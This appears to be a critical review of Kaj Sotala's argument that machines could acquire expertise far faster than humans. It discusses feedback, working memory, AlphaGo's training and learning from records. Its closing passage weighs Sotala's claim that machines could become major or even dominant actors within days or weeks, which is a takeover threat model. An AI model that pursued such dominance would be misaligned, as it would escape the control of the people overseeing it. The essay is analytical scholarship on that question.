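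Practice builds such representations only if people find out when they are wrong. Sotala cites a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau, which puts weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. A forecaster faces the same kind of problem every day and soon learns whether it rained, while an intelligence analyst faces a different problem each time and may never learn the answer. Some fields are also too chaotic for anyone to predict well, however much they practise.

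Sotala thinks machines could improve on people in both parts of expertise. People's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is small, and a machine could handle many more. He also expects that a machine with a larger working memory could learn from less data. Children who already play one instrument learn a second faster, perhaps because they can read the notes without thinking and concentrate on playing. Because the human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on limited energy, he sees no reason why humans should be the best possible learners.

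His comparison of speeds is less convincing. He notes that versions of AlphaGo trained for perhaps a year in total, while Lee Sedol had been a professional since 1995, and treats this as a roughly twenty-fold advantage. But he is counting years, and AlphaGo played vastly more games than Lee. Its shorter training time is evidence that it practiced faster, not that it learned from less data.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Sotala replies that a learner can also get feedback from records. Chess players improve by guessing grandmasters' moves, and a machine could do this with huge numbers of games at once. It could learn about people by predicting what happens next in recorded conversations. Sotala accepts that physics would probably need new experiments, but suggests that a machine could begin with fields such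 as mathematics and software security.

Events since 2016 support much of this reply. Language models have learned a great deal from written records, and mathematics has proved as accessible to machines as he expected. Progress has been slower in the areas Shanteau's list would suggest. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use for work such as choosing a new research direction.

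Records mostly cover what people chose to do, a limitation Sotala doesn't discuss. A bank's files show which borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it turned away would have. A machine can learn from the files to match the bank's best lending officer, and may do better by noticing patterns the officer missed. But to find out whether a very different policy would work, it has to lend money and wait. AlphaZero, by contrast, could try strange moves millions of times because it could use the rules of chess to determine immediately who had won.

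Sotala concludes that it remains plausible that machines could become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks. His evidence supports the weaker claim that research on expertise sets no minimum time for this. He has a good case that a machine could learn very quickly from existing records and from problems it can check itself. But if it designed a new drug, it would still have to wait months or years to see how patients responded.
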